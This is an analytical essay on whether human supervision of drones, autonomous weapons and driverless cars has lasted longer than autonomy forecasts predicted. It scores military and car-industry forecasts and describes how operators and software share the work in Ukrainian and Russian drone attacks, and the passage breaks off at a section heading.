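# Do human-supervised semi-autonomous systems last longer than forecasts of full autonomy predict?

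## What supervised and fully autonomous mean

A semi-autonomous system performs some functions by itself while a human performs, approves or monitors the others. Examples are a drone that holds its altitude while a soldier steers it, and a car that keeps its distance on the motorway while the driver watches the road. Full autonomy means that no human selects, approves or monitors a given action once the machine has started. For more than twenty years, governments, companies and engineers have forecast when drones, weapons and road vehicles would reach full autonomy, and many of those dates have passed.

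Forecasts of full autonomy are hard to check because forecasters and the people checking their forecasts often mean different things by "autonomous". Suppose a drone flies itself to a road junction and destroys a truck that a soldier marked on a screen. Someone who takes the word to mean flying without a pilot would say that autonomous drones had arrived, while someone who takes it to mean choosing the target would disagree. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, traces much of the dispute over autonomous weapons to such differences in meaning, which the parties often leave unstated. Despite international talks, states have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

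### In, on and out of the loop

The most common vocabulary describes a human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the term to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. "On the loop" came later. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) defines all three positions, which can be illustrated with a small armed drone that searches for armoured vehicles.

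With a human in the loop, a drone finds a vehicle, draws a box around it on the operator's screen and keeps circling, but cannot attack until the operator approves. With a human on the loop, the drone marks the vehicle and starts a countdown, then attacks at zero unless the operator has pressed stop. With the human out of the loop, the drone flies beyond radio range, where nobody can call it back, matches a vehicle against stored images and dives at it.

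If the operator does nothing, a drone with a human in the loop will not attack, but one with a human on the loop still can. The camera and software can be identical whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. Scharre and Horowitz explain that autonomy in this sense describes a machine's relationship to its human controller, not its intelligence. A broken radio link can also move a drone from having a human on the loop to having one out of the loop, without anybody changing a setting.

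Supervision also depends on having enough time to intervene. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the supervisor of a fast defensive weapon may be unable to stop the first wrong shot and may only be able to stop later ones. If the countdown on the imaginary drone lasted half a second, its operator would in practice be out of the loop, even if the manual described them as on the loop.

Some specialists would like to drop the vocabulary. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that whether a human is in or on the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using cruise control is in the loop if it includes everything the driver does, such as steering and switching the system on, but on the loop if it includes only speed and following distance. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, objects that "in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even ordinary missiles lack. He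 worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons. He describes a future missile that a commander authorises and an operator launches, after which its seeker finds a target and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz thinks the decisions to authorise and launch the missile supply the human judgment. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary general, whom DiNapoli cites, regards a human who gives only the initial order as out of the loop.

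The same missile can be described as both supervised and fully autonomous. It helps to consider one action at a time, such as whether a person or the missile's seeker selected a particular aircraft. Critics are right to object to the phrase "human in the loop" on its own, but their objection is much weaker when the action is specified.

### Functions, not whole machines

Scharre and Horowitz call the word "autonomous" meaningless unless the speaker names the task. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), accordingly examines weapons one function at a time: mobility, targeting, intelligence, working with other systems, and managing the machine's own condition. A drone may navigate and monitor its own battery while a person handles target selection, the decision to attack a particular object. Likewise,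 a car may drive itself across a city to an address the passenger chose.

The German Zaunkönig torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then used two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. This terminal guidance, meaning automatic steering over the last stretch to a target that somebody has already selected, was fully autonomous. But a submarine crew had found the ship and decided to sink it, so target selection stayed human. The Congressional Research Service explains that US policy still classes "fire and forget" missiles of this type as semi-autonomous because the classification depends on the operator's role rather than technical sophistication.

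Some cases are borderline. For example, a pilot may choose a group of enemy aircraft and fire several missiles at it without choosing which missile hits which plane. The US definition counts this as semi-autonomous because it allows "specific target groups". It leaves open how large a group can be before a person is no longer selecting the targets.

### Levels of automation, and the case against them

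The best-known scale of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 the human does the whole job. Through levels 2 to 4 the computer offers options, narrows them down and recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts after leaving the human time to stop it. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in what it reports afterwards. At level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell anyone. The human is in the loop at level 5, on the loop at level 6 and out of the loop from level 7 upwards.

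Road vehicles have their own scale, set out in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). Up to level 2, the human remains the driver and must watch the road. At level 3, the system drives, but a human must be ready to take over when prompted. A level 4 system doesn't need anyone ready to take over within its operating domain, which is the places, weather and speeds in which it is allowed to work by itself. A level 5 system has no such limits. The levels apply to the feature in use at a given moment rather than to the car, and the taxonomy lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms.

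The Pentagon's own advisers came to think that such scales did harm. A Defense Science Board task force reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and recommended abandoning such levels in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The task force argued that a level describes the computer, whereas a military's results depend on how the computer and its operator perform together. It added that a mission consists of many functions running at once, each with its own division of labour, which shifts as the mission goes on. The imaginary drone has no overall level because it might take off at level 7 and wait for approval to attack at level 5.

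The task force also objected to how planners used Sheridan's levels. Sheridan meant them to describe who was doing what at a given moment, but planners turned them into a roadmap, with each level a harder milestone than the one below. The task force blamed this habit for brittle designs that needed extra people to fill the gaps. This objection bears most directly on forecasting, because the roadmap makes a system at level 6 look as though it is on its way to level 10 and makes its supervisor look temporary.

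The task force still complained that the services were underusing proven automated functions, such as automatic landing and automatic return to base after a lost link. But it denied that the levels of autonomy end in full autonomy. It wrote that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level", and that a machine is no more fully autonomous than a soldier is.

That claim is true by definition if "supervised at some level" covers whoever launched the machine and set its limits. The Zaunkönig was supervised in that sense, and so is every machine anyone will ever build, so no evidence could show that supervision had ended. If supervision means that a person can intervene in the action at hand, the claim is testable, and it was already false for a few weapons in 2012. One was the Israeli Harpy, which Scharre and Horowitz describe as searching a wide area for enemy radars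 and attacking those it finds without a human knowing which ones.

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, extended the task force's argument. They were not entirely independent of the task force, since David Woods, one of the four writers, is listed as a member in Murphy and Shields (2012), *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. But they added a distinction that the report lacks. "Autonomy" is used for both self-sufficiency, whether a machine can do the job without help, and self-directedness, whether it is allowed to. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Because failure would have been so serious, a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged them from Earth. The writers use "over-trust" for the opposite mismatch, in which a machine has more freedom than competence.

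So a person may remain because the machine cannot operate alone, or because its owners will not take the risk of letting it. A forecast based on technical progress addresses only the first reason, so it can be right about what the machine is able to do and still wrong about when human supervision will end.

Several of the other myths concern automation's effect on workers. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that a machine doesn't simply replace a worker but changes the work from doing the task to setting goals and watching progress, which calls for different skills and "not always fewer humans". People also tend to use any gain in efficiency to do more work, faster. Murphy and Shields, who chaired the task force, likewise warned that coordinating people and machines might take more staff. Bradshaw and colleagues also consider "autonomous system" a misnomer, because any machine is self-sufficient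 only for some tasks in some settings. For example, a thermostat that works well in a living room would fail outdoors in Antarctica.

The evidence that human supervision will be permanent is weak. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that nearly all the most demanding deployments up to 2013, including military drones, planetary rovers and disaster robots, kept experts in crucial roles. But those technologies were young, and they accept that some factory jobs can be done without people. They give good reason to expect supervisors to remain for some time, but little evidence of how long.

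### Four milestones that forecasts confuse

Imagine that a defence ministry published this forecast in 1990: "By 2000, mine-clearing vehicles will work without an operator." The forecast is more specific than many because it names a function and a date, but it could still mean at least four things. The history below is invented.

| Milestone | What happens | Year | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
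| First demonstration | A prototype clears a lane on a test range | 1999 | 1 year too late |
| First operational use | An army unit sends one down a real road | 2006 | 6 years too early |
| Routine use | Several battalions use the vehicles every week | 2017 | 17 years too early |
| Use in most missions | Over half of all clearance runs have no operator | Not by 2026 | At least 26 years too early |

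The ministry can cite 1999 to argue that its forecast was slightly too cautious, while a sceptic can cite 2026 to argue that the forecast was a generation too early and that the error is still growing. Both have their facts right. The demonstration may not belong in the table, because engineers at a test range usually keep a stop button within reach, which puts a human on the loop.

The last milestone also depends on what counts as a mission. If the army counted only missions on flat, dry roads, the vehicles might have passed the halfway mark years ago. Anyone who reports that a machine now does "most" of a job without people should therefore state the operating domain as well as the percentage.

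### What would count as persistence

A forecast can be used to test whether supervision has lasted longer than predicted only if it names a function, a milestone and a date that has passed. There is evidence that supervision has outlasted the forecast if the function was predicted to be fully autonomous by that date, but a person still selects, approves or monitors the system's actions in ordinary use. The evidence is stronger when the delay is longer and when a larger share of missions involves a person. If the forecast was for 2035, the fact that a system has an operator today is not evidence that supervision has outlasted it.

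Any function that passed into routine full autonomy on or before its forecast date would count against persistence. So would a collapse in the operator-to-vehicle ratio, the number of humans on duty divided by the number of vehicles they support. If one person per vehicle becomes one person per fifty, every vehicle still has a supervisor, but a fleet of the same size has 98 percent fewer supervisors. A count of systems "with a human" would not show this drop.

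Some cases are evidence of both autonomy and continued supervision. When an operator stops flying a drone and starts approving its targets, the machine has taken over the flying but not the approval. People who only ordered the mission, wrote the software or repair the engine should not count as supervisors. If they did, no system could be shown to be unsupervised, which is the problem with the task force's looser sense of supervision.

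Supervision also requires a person who can change the outcome. It is nominal when a human is formally in charge but lacks the time, information or attention to do so. Under SAE International's definitions, for example, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. DiNapoli similarly complains that being "in the loop" requires no minimum quality of involvement. A person who clicks "approve" on everything therefore counts as in the loop just as much as one who studies each target.

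Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015) offers a usable standard for effective supervision. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions and know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to judge whether the action is lawful. The weapon must be properly designed and tested, and operators must be trained to control it. With safety in place of lawfulness, the standard would suit a truck or a robotaxi nearly as well.

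It is difficult to tell from outside whether a supervisor still controls the system. The obvious measure is how often supervisors overrule the machine, but a low rate could mean either that the machine rarely errs or that the supervisor has stopped checking. Planting known errors and counting how many the supervisor catches would distinguish the two. Without such a test, an operator's presence on the date of a forecast shows that the job still exists but doesn't establish whether the operator still has control.

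## What was forecast and what happened by the date

By December 2026, most of the well-known forecasts about pilotless combat aircraft and driverless cars had reached their dates, and most of them had turned out too early. The military forecasts are weaker evidence for lasting human supervision than they look, because many of them were about aircraft with no pilot on board, which a person can still fly from the ground.

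A dated claim may be a goal, which an organisation wants to reach, a plan, which it intends to carry out, or a prediction, which it expects to come true. A goal may fail because nobody funded it, so a failed prediction is better evidence that the forecaster misjudged the difficulty. This section scores the three kinds of claim separately. It also distinguishes "autonomous" from "unmanned", which means only that nobody is on board. A forecast counts as met if the machines reached the milestone by the last day of the period given, missed if they did not, and open if that day has yet to come.

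### A third of the fleet

In October 2000 the US Congress set goals for the armed forces to make one-third of their deep-strike aircraft, which attack targets far behind the front, unmanned by 2010 and one-third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The law specified "unmanned, remotely controlled technology", so a fleet in which a soldier steered every vehicle by radio would have met the goals.

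Later writers have made the goal sound bolder than it was. Paisley (2007) called it a mandate in *UAVs (Follow Up)*, a post on Military.com. An article carried by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, described it as 30 percent of all Army vehicles having no driver behind the wheel. Even the RS JPO, the office responsible for military ground robots, broadened it to a third of "all ground systems" in its *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012).

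According to the Department of Defense's *RDT&E Budget Item Justification Sheet* (2001), a large funding increase from Congress had expanded and accelerated work on unmanned strike aircraft, with the aim of demonstrating one that could attack air defences and other targets "in the 2010 timeframe". A first demonstration came years early, in 2004, when Boeing's X-45A test aircraft hit a ground target with an inert guided bomb. The Pentagon merged the Air Force and Navy projects into the Joint Unmanned Combat Air System (J-UCAS), but cancelled it in early 2006, and the work never led to an aircraft in service. In 2010 the United States had no unmanned deep-strike aircraft in service.

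The ground goal formally lasted longer. In July 2012, three years before the deadline, the robotics office still described itself as "poised to be the lead in implementing" it. Then Heidi Shyu, the Army's acquisition chief, conceded that the Army would fall well short. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, though robots had been useful for jobs such as dealing with roadside bombs, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*. The Army's research and procurement account was also shrinking twice as fast as its overall budget at the time.

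Shyu attributed the failure to cost and engineering. She did not say that commanders had wanted to keep a person in charge, and the goal already allowed that for every vehicle. The failure shows how hard it was to get crews out of armoured vehicles, but it has almost no bearing on how long human supervision lasts.

### The 2005 roadmap

The Department of Defense's *UAS Roadmap 2005* (2005) went much further than Congress had. Its chart gave a five-year period in which unmanned aircraft would begin each of eleven missions, from radio relay before 2010 to airlift and the most demanding air combat by 2030. Half of the chart covered missions that need endurance and carrying capacity, and the other half covered missions that need weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Combat Without Fighter Pilots?* singled out the 2020 to 2025 date for air-to-air combat as a surprise, because people had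 thought it was much further off.

The chart's dates were predictions. Dyke Weatherington, a Pentagon official who worked on it, told reporters that it was a technology roadmap and did not direct "anybody to do anything", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?* (2005). Air Force leaders were openly doubtful. Lieutenant General Donald Hoffman said the service's analysis favoured putting a person in any aircraft big enough to hold one, because the money saved on ejection seats and displays went on secure communications instead. General John Jumper, then the Air Force chief of staff, wanted proof that a robot could match trained fighter pilots before it replaced them.

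The roadmap supported its later dates with an argument about processor speed. It said a computer would need human-like speed, memory and adaptability to replace a pilot. It estimated the brain's capacity at 100 trillion instructions a second and 100 terabytes of memory. The best supercomputers in 2005 were within a factor of ten of both figures, so the trend lines suggested they would match the brain around 2015. A processor of that speed should cost about $10,000 by 2030. Training would then consist of copying files, with "a post-flight download in seconds" taking the place of the Top Gun school for robot fighters.

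The hardware forecast held up very well. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a $1,999 graphics card that performs roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. On its own terms, the price forecast was too cautious, although an operation is not quite the same as an instruction, and other estimates of the brain's speed differ from the Pentagon's by factors of a thousand or more.

The cheap processors did not lead to robot fighter pilots, and the writers had seen why they might not. They admitted that nobody knew how much software "thinking" requires, and that programs were generally worse than people at recognising patterns. Even so, they expected automatic recognition of large numbers of military vehicles to be ready for fielding between 2005 and 2010. In April 2026 an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press, for its article *Killer robots don’t exist yet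 but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, that software trained on footage of Russian tanks still missed many that pilots could see in battlefield tests. The founder of a German company, Lancelot Systems, who had a commercial interest in the claim, told the same reporters that its next model would match the best drone pilots.

The argument also didn't account for whether officials would permit full autonomy. The roadmap acknowledged that officials were reluctant to let a machine decide when to release a weapon, but trends in processors cannot predict when that reluctance will end. Bradshaw and colleagues described this gap between what a machine can do and what its owners allow. The roadmap also plotted ten levels of autonomy, from remote guidance to fully autonomous swarms, against a calendar from 1955 to 2025. Seven years later, the Defense Science Board criticised this use of levels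 as a timetable.

### Machine decisions by 2047, and the doubters of 2025 and 2026

Four years after the roadmap, the US Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009) predicted that by 2047 computers would cut the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to millionths or billionths of a second. People would increasingly move from in the loop to on the loop, and artificial intelligence would let aircraft make combat decisions "without necessarily requiring human input". Operators would still monitor the aircraft and could override it or change its degree of autonomy at any point in a mission. All of this depended on political and military leaders first settling legal and ethical questions, including who is responsible for a machine's mistakes.

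Air Force planners called the years from 2025 to 2047 a path to "full autonomy", with automatic target engagement and swarms, but they kept a human on the loop throughout. Their forecast will therefore have been right if Air Force drones still have human supervisors in 2047.

2047 would have been far too late a date for the first machine that selects its own targets in combat. The Israeli Harpy could already do so when the Air Force published its plan, and in June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets by itself. The Air Force made a broader forecast, that aircraft would be able to learn and handle a whole range of missions by 2047, and that forecast remains open.

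The same plan set a much nearer target of September 2010 for improved control stations that would let one pilot and four sensor operators run up to four Predator or Reaper drones at once during quiet stretches of flight. In *Anticipating the Onset of Autonomy*, Grabowski and Rajkowski (2013) found that a single Predator still occupied four operators.

By the mid-2020s, people who doubted full autonomy was close were making forecasts too. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*, summarising an investigation by the Kyiv Independent in October 2025, described fully autonomous drones as "well out of reach", mainly because a small drone cannot carry enough computing power, which it needs most when jamming cuts it off from remote computers. Kate Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, added that software could tell a tank from a person but could not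 reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes guidance modules for drones, thought one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but mass deployment was "nowhere in sight".

Azhnyuk's statement separates two milestones and could be right about both. Euromaidan Press's claim in April 2026 that fully autonomous weapons "don't exist yet" is harder to defend. It based the claim on more than a dozen interviews and defined such weapons as ones that navigate, detect, select and strike without a human pilot. The Harpy fits that definition. One interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard who goes by "Walrus", also contradicted the claim, saying that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. The interviewees had good grounds for the weaker claim that autonomous attack was rare and unreliable.

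Walrus expected adoption to increase within 18 months, or by about October 2027. The article also reports that Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, said Ukraine must win the race for full autonomy no later than 2027. This is a deadline rather than a forecast, so Ukraine could miss it even if Zaluzhnyi judged the technology correctly.

| Forecaster | Claim | Kind | Milestone | Due by end of | Outcome by December 2026 |
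|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Congress, 2000 | A third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned | Goal, unmanned | Routine use | 2010 | Missed: none in service |
| US Congress, 2000 | A third of ground combat vehicles unmanned | Goal, unmanned | Routine use | 2015 | Missed by a wide margin |
| Department of Defense, 2001 | Show that an unmanned aircraft can attack air defences and other targets | Plan, unmanned | First demonstration | About 2010 | Met in tests, 2004–05 |
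| Department of Defense, 2005 | Radio relay | Prediction, unmanned | First operational use | 2010 | Roughly met: Global Hawk drones carried relays from around 2011 |
| Same | Signals intelligence | Prediction, unmanned | First operational use | 2015 | Met, with Global Hawk |
| Same | Maritime patrol | Prediction, unmanned | First operational use | 2015 | Met: a Navy Global Hawk flew patrols from 2009 |
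| Same | Attacks on air defences | Prediction, unmanned | First operational use | 2010 | Missed: Pentagon cancelled J-UCAS |
| Same | Penetrating strike | Prediction, unmanned | First operational use | 2015 | Missed: an unarmed prototype landed on a carrier in 2013 |
| Same | Strike combined with attacks on air defences | Prediction, unmanned | First operational use | 2020 | Missed |
| Same | Aerial refuelling | Prediction, unmanned | First operational use | 2020 | Missed: first test with a fighter in June 2021 |
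| Same | Radar surveillance and battle management | Prediction, unmanned | First operational use | 2025 | Missed |
| Same | Air-to-air combat in place of older fighters | Prediction, unmanned | First operational use | 2025 | Missed: US prototypes first flew in 2025 |
| Same | Airlift; strike combined with air combat | Prediction, unmanned | First operational use | 2030 | Open |
| US Air Force, 2009 | One pilot for up to four drones in quiet flight | Plan, unmanned | Routine use | September 2010 | Missed |
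| US Air Force, 2009 | Aircraft make combat decisions, human on the loop | Prediction, partly autonomous | Routine use | 2047 | Open |
| Euromaidan Press, 2026 | Fully autonomous weapons "don't exist yet" | Statement of fact, autonomous | First operational use | April 2026 | Wrong: the Harpy existed |
| "Walrus", 2026 | Increasing adoption of autonomous attack | Prediction, autonomous | Towards routine use | October 2027 | Open |
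| Valerii Zaluzhnyi, cited in 2026 | Ukraine must win the race for full autonomy | Goal, autonomous | Not stated | 2027 | Open |

Of the nine missions in the 2005 roadmap that have come due, three arrived on time or nearly so, and all three use the aircraft for surveillance, intercepting signals or relaying communications. The missions that involve releasing weapons, joining up with another aircraft in flight or directing a battle all missed their dates. The sample is small, and the results are not independent, since three of the missions were written with J-UCAS in mind and all three failed when it was cancelled.

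The forecast for air-to-air combat was not as clearly wrong as the table suggests. By 2025 Ukraine was using small interceptor drones against Shaheds, Russia's long-range attack drones. The roadmap had predicted that unmanned aircraft would fight other aircraft in that period, though the prediction was about replacements for the F-15 and F-16. DroneXL reported that skilled pilots still flew the interceptors by hand.

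Hardly any of the military forecasts gave a date for the end of human supervision. Grabowski and Rajkowski of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, reviewed more than 100 US government documents and found only fourteen that dealt specifically with autonomy. They concluded that before 2011 military planners used "autonomy" as a loose description of better robots and did not treat it as an ability to be developed for its own sake. Planners had expected unmanned aircraft to save labour, but the aircraft required more of it, because every new type needed its own logistics and often its own operators. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap FY2011-2036* likewise described the unmanned systems of the time as involving "a high degree of human interaction".

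The Pentagon's missed dates are therefore weak evidence that human supervisors lasted longer than forecast. The one time Air Force planners considered the supervisor's job decades ahead, they predicted that it would survive.

### Driverless cars

Car companies offer a better test of the question because they promised cars that would drive themselves, not unmanned taxis with remote drivers. The six promises below come from the companies' own announcements and executives.

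| Forecaster | Claim | Kind | Milestone | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars within five years | Prediction | First operational use | September 2017 | Partly met: chosen members of the public rode from April 2017, with a safety monitor |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several commercially viable models with "Autonomous Drive" | Plan | First operational use | 2020 | Missed: drivers still had to watch the road |
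| Ford, August 2016 | Level 4 cars without steering wheel or pedals, in high volume, in a ride service | Plan | Routine use | 2021 | Missed: the cars in service had safety monitors |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | Prediction | Routine use | 2020 | Missed: none |
| Waymo and Uber, September 2024 | Driverless rides in Austin and Atlanta | Plan | First use in a new city | Early 2025 | Met in Austin in March; Atlanta followed in June |
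| Elon Musk, Tesla, July 2025 | Autonomous rides for about half the US population | Prediction | Routine use | End of 2025 | Missed: service in two areas, with employees on board |

Whether Brin's promise was kept depends on how it is read. He said that people would be able to experience the cars, and by the deadline some residents of Phoenix, Arizona, could, but each car carried a safety monitor, an employee who could stop the vehicle or take over. If the promise meant rides for the general public with nobody at the wheel, Brin was about three years too early. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened such rides in October 2020, in only part of the Phoenix metropolitan area.

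Ford's plan failed more completely. The company stopped funding its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022. Musk's 2019 forecast was about four and a half years too early even for a small service, which Tesla opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat. Musk made his forecast for the end of 2025 subject to regulators' approval, but approval was not the only thing missing.

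Waymo and Uber launched by the date they had promised, but they had set that date only months ahead, for a service Waymo already ran elsewhere. Predicting when a working service will open in another city is far easier than predicting when the technology will first work. Still, the launch shows that by 2025 it was no longer safe to assume that driverless cars would always be late.

In 2015, after the early promises but before their due dates, David Mindell published the best-known case for the opposite view. Mindell is a historian and engineer at MIT who had worked with undersea robots, and *Our Robots, Ourselves* draws on deep-sea and space exploration, airliners and military drones. He argued that people wrongly imagine technology advancing in a line from human operation to remote operation to full autonomy. In his examples, machines designed to work alone gained more links to people when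 they left the laboratory, because users wanted to know what the machines were doing and to change their tasks. Automation changed where and when people were involved, and Mindell counted a programmer's decisions, made years earlier, as part of that involvement. He was sceptical of Google's plans for a car without a steering wheel and preferred designs that keep a driver engaged.

Mindell gave no date, so his thesis can't be scored the way the dated promises can. If it means that people remain involved somewhere, including those who wrote the software, it can't be proved wrong, and neither can the Defense Science Board's claim that all autonomous systems have supervisors at some level. If it means that useful road vehicles would keep a driver on board, driverless rides in Phoenix disproved it in 2020. If it means that people would leave the vehicle but keep answering its queries remotely,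 it looks right so far, since robotaxi companies employ remote helpers. Of everyone quoted here, Mindell came closest to describing what the job would become, though he didn't expect passengers to ride in driverless cars so soon.

### What the scores leave out

People remember failed forecasts, such as the promise of a million robotaxis, better than accurate ones. Hardly anybody collects forecasts that came true, like the one about signals intelligence. Lists of famous predictions, including the six car promises above, therefore contain too many failures.

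This kind of selection can mislead experts as well. Andriy Chulyk, co-founder of the Ukrainian drone company Sine Engineering, told the Kyiv Independent in 2025 that his firm was not pursuing full autonomy. He said that Tesla, despite its colossal resources, had worked on self-driving for ten years without making a product that people could be sure of. But at the time, Waymo was carrying paying passengers in several cities with nobody at the wheel. If Chulyk had used Waymo as his example, the comparison would have supported the opposite conclusion. His engineering objections, about computers small enough for a drone, don't depend on the comparison.

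The best protection against cherry-picking is to score every item on a list written in advance, so the table includes all eleven missions from the 2005 roadmap, not only the pilotless fighter. This only partly helps, because the roadmap is itself one of the better-known documents of its kind.

Forecasts that are not yet due cause a different problem, because events can already prove them too cautious but not too optimistic. Suppose that in 2010 one engineer predicted unmanned airlift for 2040 and another predicted it for 2020. If the aircraft enters service in 2026, the first engineer's date was 14 years too late. If it does not, the second engineer is still wrong, but nobody can tell yet whether the first was too optimistic. Critics can likewise call the 2047 plan too slow today, but they cannot call it too optimistic until 2047.

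Short-dated forecasts have the reverse bias. Their dates arrive sooner, and many come from companies raising money or selling cars. They make up most of the forecasts that can be scored, so a tally made in 2026 overrepresents overconfident forecasters. The size of their error is also uncertain. Ford's date passed five years ago and its forecast still hasn't come true, so any average error that includes it is a minimum.

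Studies that avoid these problems are rare. The closest to this subject is *An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense*, by two Army officers, McMillan and McPhee (2014). It compares ten Pentagon master plans for ground robots published between 1991 and 2004, following each project from one plan to the next to track schedule slips without relying on anyone's memory. Projects sometimes changed identity between plans, which makes the forecasts harder to score. The Tactical Unmanned Ground Vehicle of 1991 went through two more names and by 2001 had become the Gladiator. Anyone scoring such forecasts has to decide whether a robot that arrives late under a new name, with new requirements, is the one that was promised. The study covers schedules for remote-controlled and partly automated vehicles, and it gives no average error for forecasts of full autonomy.

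Studies of technology forecasting in general have larger samples, but they are not specifically about autonomy. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they considered very likely. Richard Albright (2002) had judges assess the list, and they found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived by the end of the century, although about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, assessed forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020 and rated their accuracy as quite high overall. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were markedly more accurate than those about physical effects.

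Both results fit the 2005 roadmap, which predicted cheap processors and signals-collecting aircraft well. Neither sample was about removing operators. Kahn, Wiener and the military forecasters were mostly asked what machines would be able to do, and an accurate answer to that does not establish when an army or a taxi company will stop paying someone to supervise them.

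## What the operator still does in Ukrainian and Russian attack drones

By late 2026 software often flew the last few hundred metres of a drone attack in Ukraine, but on most drones a person still chose the target. The most common attack drone is the FPV ("first-person view") drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies through its camera feed, often as a one-way weapon. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, estimated that drones carry out more than 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, including those that a pilot steers until impact.

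An attack without infantry can still depend on human operators. In December 2024 Ukrainian forces assaulted Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the robots by remote control, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In 2026 President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that drones and robots had captured a Russian position without infantry for the first time. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cautions that this does not make the machines autonomous, though its evidence is the Lyptsi attack more than a year earlier.

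An attack can be split into eight steps, and people and software share the work differently at each.

| Step | What software routinely does | What the operator does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Follows a stored route on long-range drones; holds a steady course on some FPV drones | Flies most FPV drones by hand; plans long-range routes | Good |
| Search | Helps to sort video from reconnaissance drones | Decides where to look | Good |
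| Detection | Marks possible targets on a screen | Checks the marks and looks for what the software missed | Fair: the figures come from officials and makers |
| Classification | Separates broad types, such as vehicles and people | Judges whose side the object is on and whether it is real | Fair |
| Target selection | Nothing on most drones | Chooses the target | Good for Ukraine, weaker for Russia |
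| Lock | Keeps hold of the chosen object's image | Marks the object and hands over control | Good |
| Terminal guidance | Steers to impact, with or without a radio link | Makes small corrections while the link lasts | Good on how it works, poor on how many drones have it |
| Damage assessment | Some analysis of video | Films and confirms the strike | Thin |

### Navigation and search

An FPV pilot controls pitch, roll, yaw and throttle by hand, sometimes with a signal delay of two or three seconds. Jamming, radio interference that cuts a drone off from its operator or satellite navigation, can end the flight at any moment. Some guidance kits therefore include a kind of cruise control. With VGI-9, which drone makers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used kits, the pilot can fix the drone's height, speed and direction so it flies straight through a jammed area. The pilot then looks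 for a target on the other side.

Software does much more of the flying on long-range drones. To reach targets deep inside Russia, they have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 km wide along the border. An onboard computer compares the view below with stored satellite and terrain data, and follows a route that usually has more than 1,000 waypoints. People do most of their work before take-off. The Lyutyi, a Ukrainian drone, reportedly accounts for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators described receiving a 15- to 20-page plan that sets out the mission minute by minute.

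In early 2025, software flew the Lyutyi for hundreds of kilometres, but a person still flew the final approach mainly by hand. FPV drones with terminal guidance reverse this order, with the pilot flying most of the way and software completing the approach. A forecast that "drones will fly themselves" would therefore be partly right about both types.

Russian forces also use AI to plan drones' routes, according to a Ukrainian news report from October (Костенко, 2026, *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект*).

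The attacking drone often does little of the searching. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published in April 2026, reconstructs how the Lancet, a Russian one-way drone that can circle while it waits for a target, gets its targets. A reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and sends video to a ground station. The crew there selects a target and passes its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. Ukrainian commanders decide where to send drones using Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield that combines information from drones, satellites, fixed cameras and scouts.

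### Detection and classification

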